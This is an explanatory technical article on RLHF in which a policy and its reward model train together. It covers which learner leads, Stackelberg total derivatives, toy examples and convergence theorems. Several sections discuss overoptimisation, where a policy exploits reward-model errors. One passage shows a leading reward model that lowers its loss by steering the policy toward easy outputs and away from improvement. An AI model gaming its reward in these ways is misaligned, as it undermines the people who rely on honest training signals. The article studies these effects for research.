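# Which learner should move faster when a policy and its reward model train together

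## What does it mean for one of two coupled learners to move faster?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system towards a goal that people can recognise but can't easily write down as a formula. Two models learn in RLHF, the policy and the reward model. The policy plays a video game, moves a simulated robot or, most importantly here, writes responses to prompts. The reward model scores each output so that a person doesn't have to judge every one. People compare pairs of outputs, the reward model learns to predict which one they prefer, and the policy learns to produce outputs that score highly.

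In the simplest version, the reward model is trained once and then stays fixed. But a policy in training soon produces output that looks little like the reward model's training data, and the scores become unreliable. Developers therefore often retrain the reward model on the policy's newer output, and they must decide how much each model learns before the other one changes. This decision sets the models' relative speed. It also determines which model effectively moves first in a game, and the order of play can change the outcome.

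Policies and reward models have been trained together since the modern method began. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots using three processes that ran asynchronously. The policy trained on the predicted reward, people compared one- to two-second clips of its behaviour, and the reward model trained on all the comparisons so far.

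### Two objectives, each depending on both models

Write θ for the policy's parameters and φ for the reward model's. Given a prompt x, the policy π_θ produces a response y, and the reward model returns a number r_φ(x, y). Suppose a person looks at two responses and prefers y_w (the winner) to y_l (the loser). The Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method for turning paired comparisons into a ranking, links that choice to the scores:

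$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Chess ratings work on the same principle, as Christiano and colleagues point out: the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds of one beating the other. Equal scores mean even odds, a gap of 1 means 73% and a gap of 3 means 95%. Only gaps count, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing. The reward model trains by minimising the average surprise at people's actual choices:

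$$L(\theta,\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big], \quad \text{with both responses sampled from } \pi_\theta$$

The policy has its own objective, here in the notation of Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*:

$$J(\theta,\phi) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\, r_\phi(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big]$$

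The first term is the average score, and the second is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has drifted from that of a reference policy, usually the model before reinforcement learning, and β sets how strongly drift is penalized. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) included the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response and to keep its responses close to those in the reward model's training data.

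Neither problem has a fixed answer while the other model is still changing. θ appears in L because the policy writes the pairs that people label, and φ appears in J because the reward model's scores define what counts as a good response. Changing either model therefore changes the best parameters for the other. As a policy improves, its responses to a prompt also get closer in quality and so harder to rank, a problem that *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) builds its method around. Results in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) are consistent with this. The final reward model agreed with human choices 74% of the time on pairs from early models, 70% on pairs that an earlier reward model had filtered for quality, and 67% on pairs from the newest policies.

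Even unlimited labels on the starting policy's responses generally won't make the reward model good everywhere, so the policy's movements still matter. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows why. The φ that best fits human choices on the starting policy's responses can do no better on the current policy's responses than a φ fitted to choices on those, and it usually does worse. The argument assumes that no setting of φ reproduces human preferences exactly, which seems a safe assumption. The reward model therefore has to fit some responses better than others, and the training data determine which.

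### Overoptimisation

The typical failure is overoptimisation, where the reward-model score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Stiennon and colleagues observed this when they trained summarising policies against one reward model, optimising some much more strongly than others, and asked people to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but with stronger optimisation people's preferences fell short of the reward model's predictions, and eventually the two were anti-correlated.

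Human labels are too expensive for mapping this curve in detail, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the humans. A 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model supplied the labels, and smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from those labels. True quality was then simply the gold score, which they could look up at any moment. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

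$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where a and b are constants fitted to the runs. The curve climbs, peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and then falls. Larger reward models had a smaller b and so a later peak. Raising the KL penalty didn't improve the curve at all. It only made the policy stop earlier along it, much as halting the run would have done, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

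The penalty in J limits how far the policy moves from a fixed starting point, but not how fast it gets there. PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm in these experiments, also implicitly penalizes distance from a *recent* version of the policy, and this does limit how fast the policy changes.

### Four things called "faster"

A learner can move faster by taking larger steps, through a higher learning rate, or by taking more steps in each round before the other learner moves. A reward model can also move faster through more frequent refreshes, where a refresh is one retraining during policy training, or through fresher labels, where people have judged what the policy writes now instead of what it wrote a month ago. In practice, a learner can be faster in one of these ways but not the others, and treating them as the same thing causes a good deal of confusion.

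Learning rate is the obvious setting to compare, but probably the least informative. In *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) gave separate learning rates to a generator, which makes images, and a discriminator, which tries to tell them from real ones. They wanted the generator to change slowly enough for the discriminator to keep up. Yet they caution that the discriminator may keep up even when the generator has the *larger* learning rate, because the two networks' steps don't disturb each other equally.

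A toy case shows why. Let the reward model have a single parameter φ whose ideal value is cθ, so that c says how strongly a change in the policy shifts the reward model's target. Let its loss be (h/2)(φ − cθ)², where h is the steepness of the loss around that target. The policy moves by δ every step, and the reward model takes one gradient step with learning rate η. The reward model then settles into trailing its target by a constant distance:

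$$\text{lag} = \frac{c\,\delta}{\eta\, h}$$

With η = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and c = h = 1, the lag is 0.1. If the target is ten times as sensitive to the policy (c = 10), the lag is 1, even though the reward model's learning rate and the policy's step haven't changed. The lag is what matters, and it depends on all four quantities, two of which (c and h) can't be read from a configuration file.

Taking more steps per round reduces the lag more reliably. If the policy in the toy case stays fixed, ten gradient steps leave 35% of the original gap and fifty leave about 0.5%. Rajeswaran, Mordatch and Kumar (2020) do this in *A Game Theoretic Framework for Model Based Reinforcement Learning*, taking many gradient steps to approximate training to convergence.

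With extra steps, the reward model only converges toward the best fit for the data it already has. In a small check, Gao and colleagues found that four passes over the same comparisons gave no better gold score than one pass, while one pass over four times as many comparisons did much better.

A reward model can also be updated often without getting new labels. In *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), the reward model updates at every training step on the current policy's own responses, but the method sorts those responses into good and bad using the reward model's existing scores. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes another lightweight update for every round, which feeds the policy's internal activations into the reward model and avoids retraining all of it. Ackermann and colleagues reuse the old labels and give more weight to the pairs that the current policy would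 be likely to write. These methods may well help, and Ackermann and colleagues report better final policies from theirs. But reweighting can only partly make up for old labels, because the weights tend to grow as the policy drifts, and their error bound grows with the largest weight.

Bai and colleagues tested the value of fresh labels with two training runs that had identical settings and the same number of comparisons, about 44,000. One run used only comparisons from early models, while the other drew equal thirds from early models, filtered responses and recent policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy from the fresher mixture. This is decent evidence that fresh labels help, since the amount of data can't explain the preference, but it doesn't establish how often to refresh them.

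In their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues found that when they gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless identical volleys. In their normal runs, labels arrived on a separate schedule, at a rate that halved each time the elapsed training time doubled. They wanted a decent reward model early, with some labels left for the new situations the agent would reach later.

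Labels also limit how much speed is worth having. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove that, in a simplified model of the problem, the true gain from optimising against a reward model grows at best like

$$\sqrt{\min\{K, \log M\}}$$

where K is the KL divergence that the policy may spend and M is the number of comparisons. Once K passes roughly log M, moving the policy further buys nothing. The logarithm is harsh. Their experiments ran from 600 comparisons to 300,000, which about doubles log M, and so by the formula raises the ceiling by only around 40%. The measured gains fitted the predicted dependence on M closely. The proof assumes that someone picks the pairs without knowing which responses are good, though, and the experiments used a fixed pool of responses. Labels gathered from a policy as it improves might do better, and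 the authors leave that case open.

KL divergence is the usual but imperfect measure of how far a policy has moved. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n sampling (write n responses, keep the top scorer) for a similar amount of optimisation. A policy can also drift in ways unrelated to reward. Two policies moving at the same speed in KL may therefore be optimising against the reward model to very different degrees.

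### Leader and follower

Lag matters because it determines which learner responds to the other. A learner's best response is the set of parameters it would reach if it trained to convergence while the other learner's parameters stayed fixed. The faster learner, called the follower, stays close to its best response. The slower learner, called the leader, in effect sets its parameters first, because the follower has already adapted by the time those parameters have had their full effect.

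The slower learner is the leader, even though the word usually suggests the one out in front. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a company that retrains its spam filter every couple of hours, while spammers rewrite their emails once a week. An email designed to beat today's filter would spend most of the week facing a filter that has adapted to it, so a sensible spammer picks the email that does best after the filter has adapted. This makes the spammers the leaders and the filter the follower. If the filter instead stays in place for months, the roles swap, and the company has to choose a filter that still works well once spammers have worked around it.

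The order in which the code updates the two learners does not show which one leads. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) describes a training loop that updates the reward model on each batch and then computes the policy's gradient with the new scores. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) also puts the judge's update first in every iteration. If anything, the learner that goes first within a round is the follower, because it catches up before the leader takes another step. Whether it actually catches up depends on the lag. If both learners take one small step per round, or both train to convergence every round, there may be no clear leader.

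Researchers call a large gap in speed timescale separation, and either learner can be the faster one. If the reward model is faster, it stays near its best response while the policy changes slowly, so the policy leads. If the policy is faster, it trains nearly to convergence between small changes to the reward model, so the reward model leads. Ordinary RLHF with a fixed reward model is the extreme case of a faster policy, in which the leader moves only once. Gauthier and colleagues regard the policy as the natural leader when the reward model retrains on the policy's output, but they also cite earlier work on RLHF that treated the reward model as the leader.

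## Why does the slower learner become the leader, and what does that change?

In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a choice and the other then responds. *Oracles & Followers* (Gerstgrasser and Parkes, 2023) illustrates this with two people who want to have dinner together but prefer different restaurants. Each gets 2 units of happiness from a shared dinner at their own favourite, 1 from a shared dinner at the other's favourite, and 0 from eating alone. If they choose at the same time, they could end up at either restaurant. If one commits first, the other does best by going along, so the first gets their favourite. A first mover who might still change their mind doesn't have this advantage, because it depends entirely on the commitment.

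Moving more slowly gives a learner something close to commitment. If the reward model retrains to convergence between the policy's small steps, the policy's parameters θ in effect determine the reward model's parameters φ.

With the policy as leader, the problem is one optimisation nested inside another:

$$\max_\theta \; F(\theta) = J\big(\theta, \phi^*(\theta)\big), \qquad \phi^*(\theta) = \arg\min_{\phi} L(\theta,\phi)$$

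The inner problem finds the reward model's best response to a given policy. The outer problem searches over policies, scoring each one with the reward model that would result from it. With the reward model as leader, the nesting reverses:

$$\min_\phi \; G(\phi) = L\big(\theta^*(\phi), \phi\big), \qquad \theta^*(\phi) = \arg\max_{\theta} J(\theta,\phi)$$

J and L are the same in both versions, but the solutions can differ.

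### The total derivative

A change in θ affects F by two routes. It changes the score that the policy earns from the present reward model, and it changes the data, so that retraining produces a different reward model with different scores. The chain rule adds the two:

$$\frac{dF}{d\theta} = \nabla_\theta J + \left(\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_\phi J$$

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient. The second needs dφ*/dθ, the rate at which the best-fitting reward model shifts as the policy changes. That looks hard to get, because φ* comes out of a training run and has no formula. The implicit function theorem gets it from a single fact, which is that the loss is flat in φ at the best response:

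$$\nabla_\phi L\big(\theta, \phi^*(\theta)\big) = 0$$

This holds for every θ, so the left-hand side doesn't change as θ changes, and its derivative with respect to θ is zero:

$$\nabla^2_{\phi\theta} L + \nabla^2_{\phi\phi} L \,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta} = -\big(\nabla^2_{\phi\phi} L\big)^{-1} \nabla^2_{\phi\theta} L$$

The cross-derivative ∇²_φθ L measures how hard a change in the policy pushes on the reward model's parameters. The Hessian ∇²_φφ L measures how strongly the loss resists the push. In the toy case from the previous section, where the loss was (h/2)(φ − cθ)², these are −ch and h, and the formula correctly returns c. Substituting gives the total derivative:

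$$\frac{dF}{d\theta} = \nabla_\theta J - \big(\nabla^2_{\phi\theta} L\big)^{\!\top} \big(\nabla^2_{\phi\phi} L\big)^{-1} \nabla_\phi J$$

In *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (2019), Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff derive this for any two smooth objectives, and Gauthier and colleagues derive it for RLHF. The derivation needs an invertible Hessian, which Gauthier and colleagues guarantee by assuming that the reward model's loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped with a single minimum). They acknowledge that this assumption doesn't hold across the whole parameter space of a large neural network.

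Gauthier and colleagues also show that the second term, which they call parameter steering, acts like a bonus on each response. The bonus estimates how training on that response would change the reward model's scores for the policy's overall output. If the labels are accurate, training on an overrated response tends to lower its score, so the bonus is usually negative. A policy that follows the total derivative would then avoid many of the reward model's errors before retraining corrects them. But the formula doesn't include true quality, so a response also gets a positive bonus if training on it makes the reward model overrate it.

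Standard RLHF with refreshes leaves the term out. Gauthier and colleagues argue that the policy then exploits the reward model's blind spots, and that retraining on the resulting data can reinforce the errors. In their small simulations, this was especially likely when the reward model lacked the capacity to represent true utility. They propose foresighted policy optimisation, which restores an approximation of the term.

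Fiez and colleagues use the total derivative to define where a leader and follower can come to rest. A pair (θ, φ) is a *differential Stackelberg equilibrium* if it meets these conditions, written here for a policy that leads and maximises:

$$\nabla_\phi L = 0, \quad \nabla^2_{\phi\phi} L \succ 0, \quad \frac{dF}{d\theta} = 0, \quad \frac{d^2F}{d\theta^2} \prec 0$$

The first two put the reward model at a strict local minimum of its loss, given the policy. The last two put the policy at a strict local maximum of F, which takes the reward model's response into account. The conditions for a Nash equilibrium, the usual equilibrium for players who move simultaneously, use plain derivatives of J instead of total derivatives of F. At a Nash equilibrium, neither learner can gain by changing alone. At a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader might gain by changing if the follower stayed fixed, but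 the follower adjusts in response.

### Leaving the response out

The inverse Hessian is hard to compute in practice. A reward model with a billion parameters has a Hessian with a billion rows and a billion columns. Approximations exist, but most methods drop the second term. Rajeswaran and colleagues drop it in both of their algorithms, one with the policy as leader and one with the learned model as leader. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also drops the term. The fast follower updates first, and the slow leader then takes a step that treats the follower's new parameters as fixed.

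Under this first-order shortcut, the policy follows ∇_θ J and the reward model follows ∇_φ L whichever of them leads, so only their speeds reflect the order of play.

In a zero-sum game, the follower minimises exactly what the leader maximises, so ∇_φ J is zero at the follower's best response and the missing term vanishes. Fiez and colleagues use this to argue that a leader facing a fully converged follower has the same stationary points with or without the term. A reward model and a policy aren't in a zero-sum game, because the reward model minimises prediction error while the policy maximises the reward model's score. The missing term is therefore usually not zero.

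Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, warns about a more general form of the same mistake. A learner can be treated as part of another's environment while it is frozen, but not during a run in which both are changing. The shortcut is only partly correct, because the reward model is frozen while the policy takes its step but changes afterwards.

The leader can also use an update between the full total derivative and the shortcut. In *Stackelberg Actor-Critic*, Zheng, Fiez and colleagues (2021) add a constant λ to the diagonal of the Hessian before inverting it, because the Hessian of a neural network can be close to singular. With λ = 0 the leader follows the full total derivative, and as λ grows its update approaches the shortcut. An intermediate λ in effect assumes that the follower responds less than it really does.

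The shortcut also weakens the claim that a slow learner plays a Stackelberg game. Gerstgrasser and Parkes show that an optimal leader reaches a Stackelberg equilibrium if the follower fully adapts to each leader policy under consideration and the leader's reward comes only from play against the adapted follower. They classify several published methods as lacking this guarantee because those methods break one of the two conditions. A slow policy trained with the shortcut meets the first condition whenever it stops to let the reward model catch up, but it breaks the second because the old reward model scores each proposed change. Slowness puts a learner in the leader's position, but the learner also needs the missing term or a substitute to benefit from it.

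### Evidence that update frequency decides who leads

The spammers in the previous section came from Zrnic and colleagues' work on strategic classification, in which people (the "agents") change their features to get a better decision from a classifier. Zrnic and colleagues prove that, if the gap in update frequency is large enough, play reaches the equilibrium in which the slower side leads. That is the classifier if it retrains less often than the agents adapt, and the agents if it retrains more often. Both results concern long-run averages.

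When the agents lead, the proof requires two conditions besides a gap in update frequency. The classifier must converge to its best response between the agents' moves. The agents must also have *no regret* measured against the classifier's reaction, meaning that their average loss after the classifier retrains must approach that of the best single choice they could have stuck with, also measured after retraining. The theorem doesn't apply to agents who react only to the current classifier.

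A learner can meet that requirement without computing a Hessian. When the classifier leads, Zrnic and colleagues have it make a small random change to its parameters, wait for the agents to adapt, measure the loss, and adjust accordingly. The measured loss already includes the agents' response, so trial and error captures the implicit term. A policy-gradient step in RLHF also uses trial and error, but the reward model stays fixed during the trial.

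People sometimes learn to lead in this way. Zrnic and colleagues cite research on ride-sharing drivers who coordinated to log off, which lowered the apparent supply of drivers and triggered surge pricing, and then logged back on at the higher price. The drivers could steer the pricing algorithm because it adjusted much faster than they did.

This makes following sound like a bad deal for the algorithm. In the problems that Zrnic and colleagues analyse, though, both sides do at least as well when the agents lead. Their linear-regression case shows why most clearly. The agents can shift their features by up to a budget B and want the highest prediction they can get. Take the true coefficient to be 1. If the agents shift by m and the model then refits, its coefficient shrinks to 1/(1 + m²), because the shifted feature is now less informative. The agents' gain is therefore

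$$\frac{m}{1+m^2}$$

which peaks at m = 1. With a budget of 2, agents who lead stop at 1 and gain 0.5. Agents who follow face a model that won't change in response to them, so they use the whole budget. A leading model allows for this by shrinking its coefficient in advance, to 1/5, and the agents gain only 0.4. The model's error beyond unavoidable noise is 0.25 if the agents lead and 0.4 if it leads. Both sides benefit because the agents hold back.

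The logistic-regression result covers a classifier that separates positive from negative cases. The true labels never change, and only agents with negative labels can shift their features. These agents want to look positive, and they all shift by the same amount within the budget.

- **The classifier's side.** Any shift that makes negative cases look more positive also raises the classifier's loss. A classifier that leads therefore faces the most damaging shift for whatever parameters it picks, and the best it can achieve is min over θ of max over shifts. A classifier that follows gets to fit its parameters after the shift, so its loss is at most the max over shifts of the min over θ. The second quantity is never larger than the first.
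- **The agents' side.** As leaders, the agents can always make the shift they would have made as followers. The classifier's best response to it turns out to be the same classifier that would have led, so they get the same outcome. They may also find something better. (The exception is a leading classifier that gives the features no weight, but the agents gain nothing from that one anyway.)

Both sides can do strictly better when the agents lead. Zrnic and colleagues simulated 50,000 rounds, with the faster side updating 200 times in each. With a budget of 2, both sides did clearly better with the agents leading when 10% or 50% of cases were positive, but at 90% the two orders converged to the same losses. With a budget of 1, the losses were the same under both orders at every tested share of positive cases.

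If the policy corresponds to the agents and the reward model to the classifier, this result favours having the reward model learn faster. The analogy is loose in an important respect. A spammer cannot turn spam into legitimate mail by changing the email, so all the agents' movement is gaming. A policy in RLHF can also get better, and restraint that limits gaming might limit improvement too. Zrnic and colleagues note that they studied order preferences only for linear and logistic regression with simple agent goals.

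### A worked example

A problem with one number on each side is enough to show what the speeds do and don't change. Let the policy choose an action a, with true utility

$$U(a) = -(a-1)^2$$

so that the ideal action is 1. The reward model is a straight line through zero with slope w, and it scores an action as wa. People's labels tell it which way utility is changing near the current action, so its best response is the true slope there, w = 2(1 − a). The policy maximises the score minus a penalty for straying from zero, which stands in for the KL penalty:

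$$J(a,w) = wa - \frac{\beta}{2}a^2, \qquad \beta = 0.5$$

Its best response is a = w/β = 2w. Training starts at a = 0 with an accurate reward model, w = 2.

When both learners converge every round, the policy moves to a = 4 and the reward model refits to w = −6. The policy then moves to −12, the reward model to 26, and the policy to 52. Each round multiplies the policy's signed distance from 0.8 by −4.

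Suppose the reward model is the faster learner and refits completely after every policy step, while the policy takes gradient steps of size 0.2. From a = 0 the gradient is w − 0.5a = 2, so a rises to 0.4. The slope w then refits to 1.2, which makes the gradient 1.0, and a rises to 0.6. The next step takes a to 0.7. Each step halves the remaining distance to 0.8.

When the policy is the fast learner, it converges after every reward-model step, while the reward model moves only a tenth of the way to its best response. The policy first goes straight to a = 4. The best-fitting slope there is −6, so w falls from 2 to 1.2 and the policy moves back to 2.4. The next two rounds bring it to 1.6 and 1.2. The distance to 0.8 again halves each round, but this time the policy approaches from above.

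| Round | Both converge: a | True utility | Fast reward model: a | True utility | Fast policy: a | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 4 | −9 | 0.4 | −0.36 | 4 | −9 |
| 2 | −12 | −169 | 0.6 | −0.16 | 2.4 | −1.96 |
| 3 | 52 | −2,601 | 0.7 | −0.09 | 1.6 | −0.36 |
| 4 | −204 | −42,025 | 0.75 | −0.06 | 1.2 | −0.04 |
| Limit | none | none | 0.8 | −0.04 | 0.8 | −0.04 |

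The first policy in the fast-policy order is a small example of overoptimisation. At a = 4 the reward model predicts a gain of 8 over the starting point, while true utility has fallen by 8. A smaller reward-model step prolongs the recovery but doesn't prevent the overoptimisation, because the policy converges against the initial slope before the reward model has moved. The policy gets within 0.1 of its limit after 5 reward-model updates with a step of 0.1, and after 68 with a step of 0.01.

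The two orders end at the same place because both used the shortcut. Training can stop only where w = 2(1 − a) and a = 2w both hold, and neither equation depends on the learners' speeds. The solution is a = 0.8, short of the ideal 1 because of the penalty. So under the shortcut, the choice of order affects whether training settles and what the policy does on the way, but not where training can stop. In a problem with several stopping points, the order could also affect which one training reaches.

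The fast-reward-model order converges only if the policy's step is below 0.8, and the fast-policy order converges only if the reward model's step is below 0.4. Even full alternation converges if the penalty is strong enough, with β above 2. But a stronger penalty also moves the stopping point. At β = 4 it is 1/3, which is far from the ideal action.

The same instability occurs more generally in *performative prediction*, where deploying a predictor changes the data it later receives. A theorem in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) guarantees that repeated full retraining converges if the data's sensitivity to the predictor is below γ/β, where γ is the curvature of the loss and β is its smoothness (not the penalty). In the example, γ and β are both 1, but the sensitivity is 4, because a unit change in w moves the policy by 2, which moves the target slope by 4. Abrupt reactions can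 be worse. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a case in which retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever, while the best choice is 1/2. *Performative Prediction* (2020) distinguishes full retraining from a single gradient step per round. Rajeswaran and colleagues saw similar instability in robot-control experiments when both learners made full best responses at once.

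### What happens when the policy allows for the response

Now put the missing term back, with the policy as leader. Substituting the best response w = 2(1 − a) into J gives

$$F(a) = 2(1-a)a - \tfrac{1}{4}a^2 = 2a - 2.25a^2$$

which peaks at a = 4/9, or about 0.44. The policy stops well short of 0.8, because going further would lower the slope and the score multiplies that slope by the whole distance from zero. Stopping early pays in terms of J, which is 0.44 there compared with 0.16 at a = 0.8. True utility is worse, at −0.31 instead of −0.04. The compromise of Zheng and colleagues lands in between, at about 0.57 with λ = 1 and a reward-model loss of ½(w − 2(1 − a))².

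Suppose the reward model also has an offset b, so that it scores an action x as b + wx, and b is fitted so that the score at the current action a equals the true utility there. The slope w still falls as a rises, but b rises by exactly enough to compensate, so the implicit term cancels. F(a) becomes U(a) − a²/4, and the policy stops at 0.8 with or without the total derivative.

Adding a constant offset to every Bradley–Terry score doesn't change the predicted preferences, so comparisons between two of the current policy's responses determine the slope but not the level. Comparisons against a fixed reference response do anchor the level, and Gauthier and colleagues assume such comparisons in their pairwise analysis. If the reward model in the example again has only a slope, but is fit to the true difference in utility between the current action and action 0, its best response becomes w = 2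 − a. The policy then overshoots to 1.33 with the shortcut and stops at 0.8 with the total derivative.

Zheng and colleagues give a similar example from actor-critic learning, where the critic is a learned function that predicts how much reward the policy (the actor) will earn. The true reward is −θ²/5, and the critic is again a slope without an offset, fitted to the reward at the current action. At the critic's best response, the plain gradient is half the true gradient, while the total derivative equals it. Both methods stop at θ = 0, but in their simulation the plain gradients cycled around that point before settling there, and using the total derivative removed the cycling.

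Anticipating the follower makes the policy maximise the score it will get *after* the reward model has refitted, so it helps to the extent that refitted scores match the true value of the policy's own output. When they match, the total derivative corrects errors that the shortcut would exploit, but when only the slope is right, it pushes the policy towards whatever keeps future scores high, even at the expense of true quality. The agents in the regression example also held back to keep the model's coefficient high, and this happened to help the model too, whereas holding back at a = 0.44 benefits only the policy.

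### A reward model that leads

The same mathematics has a stranger consequence when the reward model leads. Its total derivative is

$$\frac{dG}{d\phi} = \nabla_\phi L - \big(\nabla^2_{\theta\phi} J\big)^{\!\top}\big(\nabla^2_{\theta\theta} J\big)^{-1}\nabla_\theta L$$

The first term improves the reward model's predictions for the current policy. The second lowers the loss by shifting the policy, which adapts to the reward model's scores. The reward model can therefore reduce its prediction error by steering the policy towards outputs that are easy to predict, whether or not they are good.

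In the example, suppose that labels become noisier for larger actions, adding a²/2 to the reward model's loss whatever its slope. Under the shortcut, training still stops at a = 0.8 with an accurate slope of 0.4. With the total derivative, the reward model settles on a slope of 0.34 and the policy settles at a = 0.69, where the accurate slope would be 0.62. The reward model underrates larger actions, despite the added error, because this keeps the policy where the labels are cleaner.

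Something similar could happen with language models. Bai and colleagues' reward model agreed with people less often on pairs of responses from newer, better policies, so a reward model that followed the total derivative of its loss might lower that loss by limiting how much the policy improves.

Performative prediction has names for the two outcomes. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) defines a predictor as *stable* if retraining leaves it unchanged, and as *optimal* if it minimises the loss on the data that its own deployment produces. A predictor can be one without being the other. A leading reward model that uses the shortcut can stop only at a stable point, while the total derivative is meant to lead it to an optimal one. The optimal point is by definition better for a forecaster that only needs to be accurate. But a reward model has to guide the policy as well as predict labels,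 so ignoring the policy's response is arguably safer when the reward model is slow.

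## What do the convergence theorems require, and do they favour either order?

The main convergence theorem for two coupled learners requires one learner to be much faster than the other and the faster one to have a well-behaved best response. It applies whether the faster learner is the reward model or the policy, but a particular problem can meet the requirements under one order and fail them under the other.

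The theorem comes from stochastic approximation, the study of algorithms that solve equations using noisy measurements. Training on random batches is one such algorithm, since it uses each batch's noisy measurement of the gradient to find parameters where the true gradient is zero. With two learners, there are two equations, and each contains both learners' parameters.

### Two noisy updates at different speeds

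Suppose the policy is the slow learner. At step n, both learners update:

$$\theta_{n+1} = \theta_n + a(n)\big[h(\theta_n,\phi_n) + \text{noise}\big], \qquad \phi_{n+1} = \phi_n + b(n)\big[g(\theta_n,\phi_n) + \text{noise}\big]$$

Here h is the policy's gradient ∇_θ J, and g is the reward model's descent direction −∇_φ L. The step sizes a(n) and b(n) both shrink during training, but a(n) shrinks faster, so a(n)/b(n) goes to zero.

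Over a stretch of training in which the reward model's step sizes add up to 1, the policy's step sizes add up to roughly a(n)/b(n). Late in training, then, the policy barely moves in the time the reward model needs for a full adjustment. *Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?* (Bhatnagar, Borkar and Guin, 2022) describes the slow learner as "quasi-static" on the fast learner's timescale, and the fast learner as "quasi-equilibrated" on the slow learner's timescale.

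This splits one hard problem into two easier ones. First hold θ fixed and let the reward model follow its own gradient:

$$\frac{d\phi}{dt} = g(\theta,\phi)$$

If it settles, it settles at its best response φ*(θ). Then put that best response into the policy's equation:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = h\big(\theta, \phi^*(\theta)\big)$$

If the policy settles too, at some θ*, the pair (θ*, φ*(θ*)) is the natural candidate for where training ends. Borkar (1997), in *Stochastic approximation with two time scales*, proved that the noisy updates do converge to it, with probability 1, under certain assumptions. Heusel and colleagues list them as follows:

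1. **Smooth gradients.** Moving the parameters some distance changes h and g by at most a fixed multiple of that distance. Networks with ReLU units, which have kinks, fail this condition.
2. **Step sizes.** The sums of a(n) and of b(n) are infinite, the sums of their squares are finite, and a(n)/b(n) goes to zero. The infinite sums let each learner travel as far as it needs to, and the finite sums of squares make the noise die out.
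3. **Zero-mean noise.** The errors in the gradients average to zero given everything that has happened so far, and their variance stays bounded.
4. **Attracting rest points.** For each θ, the fast equation pulls φ to a best response φ*(θ), which changes smoothly with θ. The slow equation pulls θ to θ*.
5. **Bounded parameters.** Neither learner's parameters run off to infinity.

Borkar originally required each rest point to attract from every starting point. Heusel and colleagues use a later extension that allows rest points to attract only from nearby starting points, which suits neural networks better but guarantees less.

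The theorem requires the ratio of the reward model's step size, b(n), to the policy's, a(n), to grow without limit, but it can grow very slowly. One allowed pair is a(n) = 1/(n+1) and b(n) = 1/(n+1)^0.6, for which the ratio is about 6 after 100 steps, 40 after 10,000 and 250 after a million. Bhatnagar and colleagues give another pair, a(n) = 1/(n+1) and b(n) = log(n+2)/(n+2), for which the ratio is still only about 14 after a million steps.

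The two objectives don't have to be opposites, so the theorem isn't limited to zero-sum games. But the slow equation uses the policy's plain gradient, so training converges to a stopping point of the first-order shortcut from the previous section. To converge to a Stackelberg equilibrium, h would have to be the total derivative. The theorem would also cover that case if the total derivative met the same conditions.

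### Swapping the two learners

If the policy is fast instead, the assumptions about the two learners swap. The policy must have an attracting best response to every reward model, and the reward model must settle when it faces that best response. Vidyasagar (2026), in *Convergence of Two Time-Scale Stochastic Approximation*, proves a related theorem for a slow variable and a fast variable in any two smooth equations, without assigning a role to either variable. Bhatnagar and colleagues prove that an actor-critic algorithm still converges when its usual speeds are reversed.

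With one parameter on each side, it is easy to see what the swap changes. Measure θ and φ as distances from a rest point, and approximate the gradients near it by straight lines:

$$h \approx p\theta + q\phi, \qquad g \approx r\theta + s\phi$$

The numbers p and s describe how each learner's gradient changes as that learner moves. With the reward model fixed, the policy returns to the rest point if p is negative and moves away from it if p is positive. The sign of s has the same effect on the reward model when the policy is fixed.

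If the reward model is fast, it settles only if s < 0, and it settles at φ = −rθ/s. Substituting this into h gives the policy a combined rate of (ps − qr)/s. Since s is negative, the policy settles only if ps − qr > 0. Repeating the steps with a fast policy gives:

| Order | The follower settles if | The leader then settles if |
|---|---|---|
| Fast reward model | s < 0 | ps − qr > 0 |
| Fast policy | p < 0 | ps − qr > 0 |

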